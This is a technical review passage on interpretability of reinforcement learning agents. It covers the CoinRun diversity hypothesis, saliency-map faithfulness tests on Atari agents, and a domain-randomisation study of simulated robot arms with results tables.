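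The number of training levels affects both interpretability and generalisation, so a correlation between them across training-set sizes doesn't show that readable features help an agent generalise. Comparing the two agents trained on the same number of levels removes that influence. The agent with the higher average interpretability score did better on new levels in three of the seven pairs and worse in four. Most of the differences in test success were small enough to be due to chance. The exceptions were the pairs trained on 100 and 1,000 levels, where the agent with the less readable features did better. Seven pairs with such noisy scores are too little evidence for a firm conclusion, but nothing in them suggests that a person could pick the better of two agents trained on the same number of levels by looking at their features.

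### Problems with the scores

The two raters often disagreed, and their scores differed by an average of 17 points across the fourteen agents. For the first agent trained on 100 levels, one rater gave a score of 52.5% and the other 8.75%. The 52.5% score accounts for the apparent drop in interpretability between 100 and 300 levels. Without it, the average at 100 levels would be about 9%, and the curve would rise slightly from the start.

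The overall trend is much larger than the disagreement between the two raters. The lowest score either rater gave to an agent trained on 10,000 or more levels was 53.75%, and the highest score either gave to an agent trained on 3,000 or fewer was 52.5%.

Hilton and colleagues name two flaws in the experiment. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because the interface includes a graph of the value estimate, which is smoother when an agent has memorised its levels. A rater who expected the hypothesis to be true might then have marked those agents down. The researchers also found the scoring tedious and stopped once they thought the trend was clear, which makes a trend look stronger and tidier than it would in a study of fixed size. Stopping early is unlikely to produce a 70-point difference by itself, but imperfect blinding could also have contributed. The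 researchers describe the results as primarily illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

The scoring criteria raise a more serious problem. A feature lost marks if the value function relied on something that should be irrelevant, such as a background object. Such an object is irrelevant because its connection with success doesn't carry over to new levels. The raters were therefore partly judging whether each feature was of a kind that generalises, which makes a link between their scores and generalisation less surprising. The hill detector described earlier, for example, would score badly even if it responded reliably to the hill. Separate scores for whether a feature was consistent and whether it made sense would have let readers check whether consistency alone improves with more levels, but Hilton and colleagues give only a combined score.

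The interface also explains the value function, not the policy. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value function can predict the return by tracking the time left, even if the policy uses a working buzzsaw detector. The interface might not show that detector because it has little effect on the value function's output. The same attribution method works for any of the network's outputs, so researchers could repeat the scoring with features chosen for their effect on the policy. If the agents trained on few levels then became easier to interpret, memorisation by the value function would explain part of the trend.

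A forced-choice test would avoid much of the subjectivity. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used one for image classifiers. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit of the network and nine that activate it least, and then had to pick which of two new images, one from each extreme, activates the unit more. Guessing gives 50%, and a higher score means the participant has learned something about what the unit responds to. Applied to CoinRun, the test would use patches of the game screen and no value graph. Participants would not have to decide whether a feature was sensible, so a feature that detects hills could score 100%.

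Researchers could also score many more agents if they didn't need people to evaluate each one. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* introduces an automatic interpretability score for individual units in vision networks that correlates well with human results. Researchers would first need to check the score on game agents, because their images and features differ greatly from those of photograph classifiers.

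### The evidence from different layers

The experiment varied only the number of training levels, but the hypothesis is also about levels of abstraction. The evidence for that part comes from comparing the layers of a single agent. Hilton and colleagues found features for objects in the third of the five convolutional layers, and CoinRun's generator arranges objects differently in each level. The features in the earlier layers seemed mostly to be memorised colour arrangements, and the game has only a handful of visual patterns. The later layers contained mixtures of object combinations that were hard to decipher, and the game's rules are few and never change. Interpretable features therefore appeared at the level of abstraction where the training data was most diverse, as the hypothesis predicts.

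Another possible explanation is the network's design. Given the sizes of the filters and pooling steps, each position in the first layer depends on a patch of the screen 7 pixels wide. The patch is 16 pixels wide in the second layer, 24 in the third and 42 in the fourth, and in the fifth it can cover the entire 64-pixel screen. A 24-pixel patch can contain an object and some of its surroundings while excluding most other objects. Object features might therefore appear in the third layer of this network regardless of what the generator varied. In a 12-layer network, object features were spread over several layers, which also suggests that architecture strongly affects where they appear.

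Changing what varies would help to separate these explanations. Hilton and colleagues made one such change by retraining the agent with randomly generated characters and objects. If visual diversity makes visual features readable, the earlier layers should have become clearer, but images generated by optimisation were still clouds of colour. The prediction failed, but only in a limited sense, because the result concerns whether one visualisation technique works. Hilton and colleagues don't report scoring the retrained agent's features as they did in the main experiment.

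They draw two lessons from the failure. The first is that a lack of low-level diversity may make features at every level of abstraction harder to interpret, perhaps because the optimisation has to work back through the early layers to reach the image. This would substantially change the hypothesis, which pairs each level of abstraction with its own diversity. The second is that diversity may matter only relative to what the task requires. If a crude visual shortcut works for thousands of different-looking enemies, the agent doesn't need to develop better visual features to handle the variety.

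The corresponding test for rules would be to train agents on many versions of a game that differ in, say, gravity, the effect of touching an enemy or which object gives the reward. The diversity hypothesis predicts that the later layers would become easier to read, while the explanation based on patch size does not predict any change in them.

### Defining "diverse enough"

The second lesson makes the hypothesis more plausible but harder to test, because a defender can reconcile any result with it unless "diverse enough" is defined before anyone looks at the features. If an agent trained on a million levels has no readable features, the defender can reply that the levels were not diverse enough, or that they varied in ways the task didn't require. If an agent trained on 100 levels does have a readable feature, the defender can reply that those levels were diverse enough for that feature,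 since 100 levels can easily contain several hundred boxes.

Hilton and colleagues leave open how to measure diversity, but suggest that generalisation might provide the measure. A training set would count as diverse enough if agents trained on it do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. CoinRun agents close this gap at roughly 10,000 training levels, but agents in Cobbe and colleagues' RandomMazes needed 128,000. Interpretable features should therefore need many more training levels to appear in RandomMazes. If they appeared at 10,000 levels in both games, this version of the hypothesis would be wrong.

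This definition changes the hypothesis from a claim about environments alone to a claim that agents which generalise have readable features. Diversity then matters only as the usual way to make agents generalise. The definition also doesn't separate levels of abstraction, since one generalisation gap covers colours, objects and rules together. The gap also depends on which game levels count as new. Hilton and colleagues used all the levels CoinRun can generate, and they note that saying precisely how CoinRun lacks variety in its visuals or rules would require comparing it with a wider class of games.

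Another option is to measure the variety of the levels directly, as *Generalization through Diversity* (2023) does to choose training levels automatically. Methods of this kind often favour levels on which the agent still has a lot to learn, but several such levels may be nearly identical, and training on all of them adds little. The paper therefore compares the agent's occupancy distributions, which describe how often it is in each situation. Two levels count as different if the agent encounters different situations in them. Researchers can calculate this without examining any features, which avoids the circularity. But the result depends on the agent that plays the levels and on how one measures the distance between situations. If the distance is based on pixels, a change of background could make two otherwise identical levels seem very different.

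The most direct way to test the hypothesis is to use environments whose factors researchers can set, as Kirk and colleagues recommend. Researchers could then predict which features should become readable when the objects, appearance or rules vary. Procgen lacks such controls, which may be one reason the layer-by-layer part of the hypothesis has been tested so little.

### Later tests

Direct replications are very hard to find, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment in another game that varies the number of levels and has people score the features. Hilton and colleagues released the weights of the agents trained on different numbers of levels, the scoring interfaces, and agents for all 16 Procgen games. New raters could therefore score the original agents again, with no need to train new ones.

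Part of the reason is that few people were working on the subject. Neel Nanda's list of open problems from early 2023, *200 COP in MI*, names the CoinRun study as one of the two main attempts he had seen to reverse-engineer agents trained by reinforcement learning. The list suggests using CoinRun to predict how an agent's goal will misgeneralise, but doesn't include a test of the diversity hypothesis. The difficulty of measuring interpretability was also clear early on. In *Prioritizing research on AI existential safety*, an issue of Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a contributor named Robert found the hypothesis plausible and connected it with shortcut learning, in which a network exploits an easy regularity instead of doing the task as intended. He noted that the hypothesis was hard to check because doing so requires measuring what makes one representation "more interpretable" than another.

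The closest later work on Procgen is *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, by Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024). They added a module to the agent that maps its internal features to a two-dimensional space and sorts them into clusters. Fifteen people each watched clips from two of three games, grouped by cluster, and rated statements about the groups' interpretability from 1 to 5. The average rating was above 4 for every statement in Ninja and Jumper, but for only one of the three in FruitBot. The clusters correspond to stretches of behaviour that people can describe in words, a higher level of abstraction than single objects.

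The study doesn't show that varied levels were responsible, because it didn't compare different numbers of levels. The module also takes part in training and encourages features to form tighter clusters. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the features of an ordinary PPO agent in CoinRun with a standard visualisation method, they saw no clear clusters. Some of the readable structure may therefore come from the module.

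More is known about the mechanism behind the "only if" half, thanks to a very simple network that has nothing to do with games. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, used artificial inputs $x$ made up of 10,000 numbers, each standing for one feature. Any given feature is absent (zero) 99.9% of the time, so an input contains about ten of them. The network compresses each input to just two numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

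$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

$W$ and $b$ are learned, $h$ is the compressed version, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two numbers can't hold 10,000 features, so the network can keep only some of them.

When the training set was small, the network represented each training example as its own direction in the two-dimensional space, and the examples formed a regular polygon. With a large training set, it represented five of the features as separate directions, which formed a pentagon, and barely represented the rest. This matches the contrast Hilton and colleagues describe between features of particular training examples and features that apply to new data.

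The small-data networks could still be read, because the directions they assigned to the training examples were simple and regular, even though those assigned to the 10,000 features looked like a mess. Something similar could be true of the agent trained on 100 CoinRun levels. The raters were looking for objects, so a feature that means "near the end of level 37" would have seemed to respond to a meaningless collection of scenery. Grouping a feature's strongest responses by training level and time step would show whether it has this kind of meaning. If it does, narrow training produces features that are readable in different terms, and the "only if" half of the hypothesis holds only for features that describe the game in general.

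The toy network also gives an idea of what "enough" might mean. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher who replicated the result, varied how rare the features were and found that the network learned general features once each had appeared about ten times in the training set. If each feature is present 0.1% of the time, that takes around 10,000 examples. The relationship was less clear in networks with more than two hidden dimensions, and the threshold of ten doesn't carry over to CoinRun, where 100 levels already contain 100 coins. But the result suggests counting how often each feature occurs, and in how many different combinations, instead of counting levels. In CoinRun the coin always occurs in the same combination, next to a wall at the end of the level.

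In another of Jermyn's experiments, one example appeared five times in a training set of 30,000. The network memorised that example and also learned four general features. Hilton and colleagues had asked whether the unreadable features that come from narrow training persist when training is diverse. Memorised and general features coexisted in this small case, so finding some readable features in an agent doesn't rule out memorised ones.

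Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), a follow-up to the work of Henighan and colleagues, complicates the part of the argument about incentives. Henighan and colleagues had found a middle range of training-set sizes in which they couldn't tell what the network was doing. The follow-up traced this largely to training that had failed to find the best solution. With better-chosen learning rates, memorising gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, although the memorised units gradually changed from single examples to clusters of similar ones. Yet the original networks had learned general features from 10,000 examples or fewer, so over a wide range they did so even though memorising would have fitted the training data better. What a network learns therefore depends on how well the training procedure optimises as well as on the data, and how much diversity is enough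 could change with the learning rate.

The most extensive evidence on the "if" half comes from image classifiers, and it is discouraging. Zimmermann and colleagues ran their forced-choice test on nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. In two comparisons between networks of similar design, those trained on 400 million images from the web were no more interpretable than those trained on about a million labelled photographs. With real images as examples, participants scored around 80% on all nine networks, and slightly lower on the most modern designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. The networks' classification accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%, with no matching change in interpretability.

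This doesn't refute the hypothesis. A million photographs of a thousand kinds of object may already be diverse enough, in which case more data would add nothing, just as interpretability in CoinRun stopped rising after 30,000 levels. The networks trained on web images also learned to match pictures with text, so the data was not the only difference. But the result does count against the simple expectation that agents will keep getting easier to interpret as their training broadens and their performance improves. With artificially generated example images, a network trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool it, scored substantially higher than its ordinary counterpart, although real images were still more helpful for both.

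The newest related experiment varies diversity in a controlled way, which is difficult in Procgen. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained language models with the settings of GPT-2 Small on abstract patterns, in which each word plays a role such as A or B. A model can learn the pattern itself or take a shortcut by learning which words usually play which role. The study varied the number of training examples from 200 to 200,000, the vocabulary from 50 to 10,000 words, and the number of rules from 2 to 10. It also varied the share of words that always had the same role in training, from none to all, and reversed those roles in the test.

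The study looked for attention heads, a type of component in language models, that represent a word's role independently of the word itself. It measured them by intervening on the model, without human judgement of whether a feature made sense, and reports that data diversity drives their emergence. This result supports the idea that variety produces general mechanisms by making shortcuts less useful, and the study avoids the CoinRun experiment's subjective scoring and single measure of diversity. However, the researchers knew in advance which mechanism to look for. Nobody has a list of the mechanisms to look for in a game agent, and general mechanisms missing from the search could remain unreadable however varied the training was.

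## Saliency maps and robot arms trained with randomised visuals

*Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) varied the appearance of the training environment, whereas the CoinRun experiment varied the number of levels and kept the game's small set of graphics fixed. The researchers trained simulated robot arms to reach for a ball. Some agents saw only the simulator's standard visuals, and others trained with domain randomisation, which changes the colours and textures of the scene at random. Engineers use this technique so that a robot trained in simulation will work in the real world, where things look different.

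One of their main tools was the saliency map, a picture showing which parts of an observation most affect the agent's output. Researchers had been making such maps for game agents for several years, and there was already reason to doubt the conclusions they drew from them.

### Covering parts of the image

Occlusion is the simplest way to make a saliency map. The researcher covers a small patch of the image, for example with a grey square, runs the network again and records how much the output changes. Repeating this across the image gives the map. The method needs no access to the network's hidden layers, but the cover can distort the map because the network may respond to the cover's edges and colour.

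Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred each patch instead. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M_{ij}$ a mask that is close to 1 at position $(i,j)$ and fades to 0 over a few pixels. The altered frame is

$$I'_{ij} = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The frame stays sharp everywhere except around $(i,j)$. If the ball in Pong is there, the blur makes its position uncertain without adding a new object.

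The saliency of that position for the policy is

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \ell(I) - \ell(I'_{ij}) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\ell$ is the list of logits, the raw scores that the network converts into action probabilities. For the value function, the formula uses the squared change in the value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues calculated saliency at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered copies of an 80 by 80 frame, and enlarged the resulting map to cover the screen.

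Suppose an agent with three actions has logits (2, 0, 1). If blurring the ball changes them to (1, 1, 1), the ball's saliency is ½(1 + 1 + 0) = 1. If blurring the score display changes them to (2, 0.2, 1), its saliency is 0.02. But if blurring some other patch changes them to (3, 1, 2), that patch has the highest saliency of the three, 1.5, even though the action probabilities are unchanged, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect them.

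To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert player and added to each frame a row of pixels that revealed the expert's next move. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. Both groups played at or above human level and their play looked the same, but in all three games the saliency maps highlighted the added pixels only for the agents that could use them as hints. The maps also helped people identify the more robust agent. Of 31 students who watched both kinds of agent play Breakout, 35.5% correctly chose the control agent from video alone, and 58.1% did after seeing the maps.

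This shows that occlusion can find a strong cue in a known place. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) builds a version of the Atari console with fully known inner workings for testing explanations. It points out that the original study verified its maps only in this case, since nobody knew the right answer for natural cues.

Dai and colleagues found a problem with the blur when they applied it to robot arms. Some agents seemed to mistake the blurred spot for the ball they were meant to reach. They replaced the blur with a circle, 5 pixels in radius, cut from the average of many frames of the agent's normal operation. The ball appears in a different place in each episode, so it mostly fades out of the average, and covering it this way comes close to showing the scene without a ball. They measured saliency as the plain distance between the original and altered outputs:

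$$S(i,j) = \lVert F(x) - F(x'_{ij}) \rVert_2.$$

They also found that the average image was a better baseline than a black one for integrated gradients.

Using the average also has a drawback. An object that looks the same in every frame also appears in the average, so covering it changes nothing, and its saliency will be near zero even if the agent depends on it. Dai and colleagues preferred occlusion to the other methods they tried because its maps looked best to them. This is a judgement of the maps' plausibility, so their faithfulness still has to be tested separately.

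### Testing claims by changing the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers used saliency maps of game agents. They collected 46 claims based on such maps from a set of 90 papers. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent playing Seaquest had mistaken a diver for an enemy.

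They then tested three hypotheses of their own. They changed the state of the game rather than editing pixels, and the game rendered the new screen, so the agent always saw an image the game could produce. They used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers place every object, and made three kinds of saliency map for each changed scene.

The first hypothesis concerned Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Good agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and saliency tends to be high there, so researchers had said that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If they do, saliency should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. Instead, saliency on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the ball and paddle along with the bricks did not restore the pattern.

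This result is stronger evidence against the explanation drawn from the saliency map than against the map itself. The agent may have been responding to the gap in the wall, but only when the gap was in its usual place. Breakout starts with the same wall every time, so an agent does not need to recognise tunnels in general. The diversity hypothesis would predict a feature tied to position in this way, but Atrey and colleagues did not test whether training agents on varied walls would make the saliency move with the tunnel.

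The second test used Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent was using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers froze the displayed score, made it count down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Reward suffered to differing degrees, usually because the agent died early, so the map was right that the score mattered. But saliency on the score stayed much the same whichever change they made. For one of the three types of map, changes in saliency and changes in reward correlated at only 0.04 to 0.27 over time. (The text calls all but one of these four correlations insignificant, whereas three of the listed p-values are below 0.001. The correlations are weak in either case.)

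The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach. The blur method gave this weak support in ordinary play, where saliency and distance correlated at between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions directly, the relationship disappeared for four of them and was weak for the fifth. Something else that changes during play, such as where on the board the encounters happen, may have produced the original correlation.

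Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their tests cover two games and one arbitrarily chosen training algorithm, but the first two cases show a general problem with saliency maps, which can correctly mark a region as influential without showing what information the agent takes from it.

### Scoring the maps

Changing the game tests one explanation at a time, so researchers need a score to compare whole methods. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five occlusion-like methods on four games. As a sanity check, they first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a map reflects what the agent learned, this should change it a great deal.

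The maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed surprisingly little when the output layer was scrambled. Replacing the blur with black circles made hardly any difference, but counting only the change in the chosen action's output largely fixed the problem. The original formula adds up changes across all actions, so a rise or fall in all the outputs counts as saliency even if it favours no action, as when they change from (2, 0, 1) to (3, 1, 2). Dai and colleagues' formula also combines all the outputs, so it may share this weakness.

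Huber and colleagues next measured insertion. They started with every pixel on the screen obscured and uncovered the pixels in the order the map ranked them, most important first. With a good ranking, the output for the original action should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. The results depended heavily on how they obscured the screen, and no method did well on every version of the test. In Ms Pac-Man, maps made with black patches scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, against 0.53 for a random ranking. When the hidden pixels were random colours instead, the same maps scored 0.54 and the random ranking 0.85.

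A more recent method, VisionMask, trains a separate network to draw the maps. Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, presented it in 2025. The network produces one mask for each possible action. Training favours masks that cover little of the screen, lead the agent to choose the action in question, and leave it undecided when it sees only the rest of the image. The study scores faithfulness in three ways. Insertion works as above, and deletion is the reverse: the evaluator removes the most important pixels first, and a fast drop is good. The third score, accuracy, is the share of frames in which the agent chooses the same action after masking:

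$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(s_k) = \pi(s_k \odot m_k + r \odot (1 - m_k))\big].$$

Here $s_k$ is a frame, $m_k$ its mask with values from 0 to 1, and $r$ the reference image that fills the hidden parts. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the two actions match and 0 otherwise.

In Super Mario Bros, VisionMask scored 95.9% on accuracy and 67.6 on insertion, while the blur method scored 16.9% and 20.2. The two were much closer in a highway-driving simulator, at 98.1% and 92.7% for accuracy and 25.8 and 24.7 for insertion. Part of VisionMask's advantage comes from the design of the comparison, because its training directly rewards masks that preserve the agent's action, while the blur method was not designed to produce masks. The choice of $r$ also affects the scores. In Mario, filling the hidden parts with the game's background gave VisionMask an insertion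 score of 67.5, and filling them with black gave 51.7, although black gave the better deletion score.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, also lists sensitivity to how an evaluator replaces pixels, and adds sensitivity to patch size and to the choice of output to measure. A faithfulness score therefore holds for a particular way of hiding information. Ratings by people do not solve this problem. In Zuo and colleagues' survey of 63 people, over 89% said the maps helped them understand the agents, which is evidence that the maps are convincing but not that they are faithful. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a result with the same limitation, in which the maps of Atari agents grew more like human gaze as the agents improved.

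### Do better masks go with better generalisation?

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to connect saliency with performance in new environments. They trained an agent to follow a lane on one simple map in Duckietown, a driving simulator, and tested it on ten maps. Like VisionMask, their method trains a network to find a small mask that preserves the agent's actions. They marked the edge line and the dashed centre line by hand as the features that should matter, then measured how much of these lines each mask kept and how much of the background it removed.

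Neither measure alone explained much of the variation in reward on all four of the maps they analysed, but the product of the two explained between 50% and 76% of it. All the masks were for the same agent. The researchers produced them by changing how strongly training penalised large masks, and they measured the reward the agent earned while seeing only the masked image. The correlation therefore shows that this agent drives better when it can see the lines and can't see the scenery, but it doesn't show whether agents with cleaner saliency generalise better than others.

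The experiment partly explains why the agent failed. On nine of the ten maps, the agent earned more reward with the masked images than with the full ones, so the scenery was interfering with its driving. In failures on two of the harder maps, the mask shifted from the white edge line to grass and water at a type of corner that wasn't in the training map.

### Two arms and eight kinds of agent

The robot study compares agents trained in different ways, as a test of the diversity hypothesis requires. Dai and colleagues used simulations of two real arms, the Fetch and the Jaco. The Fetch agent moves the gripper directly, and its target is a red ball on a table. The Jaco agent sets the speed of six joints, and its target can be anywhere in a cube 40 cm across, which makes the task harder. Each agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Half the agents also receive joint input, meaning the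 positions, angles and velocities of the arm's joints. The only reward is 1 for coming within 10 cm of the target's centre.

The researchers trained eight kinds of agent, covering every combination of two robot arms, with or without joint input, and with or without domain randomisation. They used PPO to train five agents of each kind from different random seeds, giving 40 networks in all. Every network had two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer, a memory layer and an output layer. For the randomised agents, the colours, textures and colour gradients of every surface except the target changed at every time step. Lighting, reflections and camera position stayed the same for all agents.

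The test used a fixed grid of target positions, 80 for Fetch and 250 for Jaco, and allowed 20 time steps to reach each one. The researchers ran it under standard visuals and then under eight altered conditions. Three added a distractor: a yellow ball, a blue ball, or a cube the same red as the target. The other five dimmed the light, added noise to the image, made the table or floor reflective, moved the camera by 20 cm, or made the robot invisible.

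The table shows the share of targets reached, averaged over the five seeds. "Plain" agents were trained with standard visuals, "rand." agents were trained with randomised ones, and "+J" marks agents with joint input.

| Test condition | Fetch plain | Fetch rand. | Fetch+J plain | Fetch+J rand. | Jaco plain | Jaco rand. | Jaco+J plain | Jaco+J rand. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.650 | 0.995 | 0.991 |
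| Yellow ball | 0.993 | 0.970 | 0.875 | 0.995 | 0.281 | 0.640 | 0.451 | 0.987 |
| Blue ball | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.720 | 0.650 | 0.914 | 0.991 |
| Red cube | 0.775 | 0.913 | 0.243 | 0.963 | 0.274 | 0.636 | 0.258 | 0.970 |
| Dim light | 0.467 | 0.893 | 0.325 | 0.983 | 0.874 | 0.473 | 0.587 | 0.442 |
| Noise | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.970 | 0.635 | 0.575 | 0.478 | 0.896 |
| Reflections | 0.447 | 0.972 | 0.570 | 0.985 | 0.734 | 0.429 | 0.618 | 0.946 |
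| Camera moved | 0.008 | 0.093 | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.394 | 0.141 | 0.399 | 0.356 |
| Invisible robot | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.916 |

The difference between the agents was clearest with the red cube. With joint input, the success rate beside the cube was 0.243 for the plain Fetch agents and 0.963 for the randomised ones. For Jaco, the rates were 0.258 and 0.970. The plain agents apparently learned to go towards something red, which worked in training because only the target was red. A yellow ball also misled the plain Jaco agents much more than a blue one did, perhaps because yellow in a camera image is a mixture of red and green.

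How much randomisation helps may depend on where the distractor cube stands. Dai and colleagues also tested the best agent of each kind with the cube in nine different positions. With joint input, average success was then 0.49 for the randomised Fetch agent and 0.35 for the plain one, and 0.46 against 0.20 for Jaco. The researchers emphasise that success varied little between positions. But these averages are far below the 0.963 and 0.970 of the main test, so randomisation seems to have only reduced the confusion.

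Joint input made the plain Fetch agents more vulnerable to the cube, reducing their success from 0.775 to 0.243. Dai and colleagues suggest that an agent without joint input develops better vision because it must find its own arm in the image, and that this also helps it tell a cube from a ball.

Training with randomised colours and textures helped less when the changes were of a different kind. In dim light, the randomised Jaco agents did worse than those trained without randomisation, whether or not they received joint input. Moving the camera worsened every agent's performance. As in CoinRun when the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, variety in one property did not prepare the agents for changes in another.

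Agents trained on highly varied visuals can still fail in a scene that looks simple to a person. Jaco agents trained with randomised visuals and no joint input were almost perfect under those visuals, but their success rate in the plain scene was only 0.650. This is the most surprising figure, because engineers expect plain visuals to be an easy special case of random ones. Constant random textures may almost never produce a clean, uniform scene, so the agents could treat it as unfamiliar. The gap was the same when the random visuals stayed fixed within each episode.

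### Where saliency and performance disagreed

Dai and colleagues made saliency maps for the standard scene and for the scenes with the yellow ball and the red cube. The Fetch agents' maps generally matched their test results. Agents trained without randomised visuals showed saliency on the distractors, while those trained with them mostly did not.

Saliency on the distractor cube was a poor guide to how much the cube lowered success in these comparisons. Among the randomised Fetch agents, the one with joint input showed saliency on the cube and the one without it showed none, yet the cube lowered success by only 3 percentage points for agents with joint input and by 7 for those without. Among the plain Jaco agents, the one without joint input showed strong saliency on the cube and the one with it showed very little, but both kinds of agent lost more than 70 points, with almost no difference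 between them.

Saliency and failure could disagree for several reasons. The cube may slightly change an agent's outputs without changing the movement it chooses, so the map highlights a cube that doesn't cause failure. An agent that responds to the total amount of red in a region may barely react when a small circle covers part of it, so the map can miss a distractor that does cause failure. The comparison is also uneven, because each map came from the best of five agents on a single frame, while the success rates average over all five agents and every target. Producing maps for all 40 networks and quantifying the saliency on the distractor would show how much of the disagreement is real.

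The randomised Jaco agent without joint input can locate its arm only by sight, and making the arm invisible reduced its success rate to 0.007. Its saliency map did highlight the arm, but so faintly that the researchers nearly missed it. Making the arm invisible gave much clearer evidence than the map, although the drop in success could come partly from how unfamiliar the scene looks without a visible arm.

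The study's clearest finding about what an agent uses came from making the arm invisible. Jaco agents trained with randomised visuals and given joint input still reached 91.6% of targets, so they were locating the arm through their joint sensors. Agents trained without randomisation reached 0.1%, although they had the same sensors. Relying on the sensors was presumably easier when the arm's appearance kept changing during training.

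### Filters with more structure

Dai and colleagues also looked inside the networks by generating images that strongly activate individual filters. This technique had produced only clouds of colour for most layers of the CoinRun agent, but it worked better here. In the first layer, the randomised agents had high-contrast edge detectors, while the plain agents had simpler, more colourful patterns. In the second layer, many of the randomised agents' images showed something like the red target surrounded by blue-green. Images for the policy and value outputs were largely uninterpretable.

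To measure structure without relying on the eye, they used power spectral entropy. A Fourier transform rewrites a filter's grid of weights as a sum of wave patterns of different widths and directions. If $\hat{W}_{uv}$ is the strength of one wave pattern in a filter $W$, after subtracting the filter's average weight, the share of the total power it holds is

$$p_{uv} = \frac{|\hat{W}_{uv}|^2}{\sum_{u',v'} |\hat{W}_{u'v'}|^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_{u,v} p_{uv} \log p_{uv}.$$

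The entropy $H$ is low when a few wave patterns hold most of the power and high when the power is spread evenly. For example, a 4×4-pixel filter whose columns alternate between +1 and −1 consists of a single wave pattern, so $H = 0$. Random weights spread their power over all the patterns, so their entropy is fairly close to the maximum of log 15, or about 2.7.

The randomised agents' filters had lower entropy in both layers, clearly so in the first. The researchers compared the two sets of filters with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was 0.251 in the first layer and 0.044 in the second. Both p-values are tiny, but the test treats every filter as an independent observation, when they all come from 40 networks. The second-layer difference in entropy is too small to mean much. The weights in that layer, however, were larger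 in the randomised agents, with a statistic of 0.285.

Lower entropy generally makes a filter easier to describe, since "vertical stripes" is a better description than "noise". But a filter that is blank except for one bright pixel is also very simple, and it has the maximum entropy of log 15. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses such localised patterns. It also describes only the weights, and knowing that a filter detects edges doesn't explain why the arm moved left.

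Unit ablation measures a filter's effect on behaviour more directly. The researchers switched off one filter at a time and measured the agent's success again. They found no difference in redundancy between agents trained with and without randomisation, although they had expected randomised training to make losing any single filter matter less. Losing a filter barely affected Fetch agents, whether or not their training was randomised. The effect on Jaco agents varied, and a few first-layer filters were very important. The image generated for one filter in a randomised Jaco agent was almost black, which suggested that the filter responded to nothing, but removing it lowered success from 81% to 72%.

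### Memory

The memory layer carries information from one time step to the next. To test whether the agents used it, Dai and colleagues fixed its contents at the average values they take during normal operation. Setting them to zero would have been a harsher test, because the rest of the network might depend on a constant input from memory. The table shows success under standard visuals with working and frozen memory. The last two columns give entanglement scores, explained below, for the first convolutional layer and the memory layer.

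| Agent | Working memory | Frozen memory | Entanglement, first layer | Entanglement, memory layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch plain | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Fetch rand. | 0.983 | 0.658 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Fetch+J plain | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Fetch+J rand. | 0.997 | 0.838 | 0.24 | 1.15 |
| Jaco plain | 0.995 | 0.919 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Jaco rand. | 0.650 | 0.422 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
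| Jaco+J plain | 0.995 | 0.943 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| Jaco+J rand. | 0.991 | 0.746 | 0.65 | 1.37 |

Freezing the memory reduced the plain agents' performance by at most 8 percentage points and the randomised agents' by 16 to 33. A likely reason is that comparing frames helps to find the target when every surface except the target changes colour at each step.

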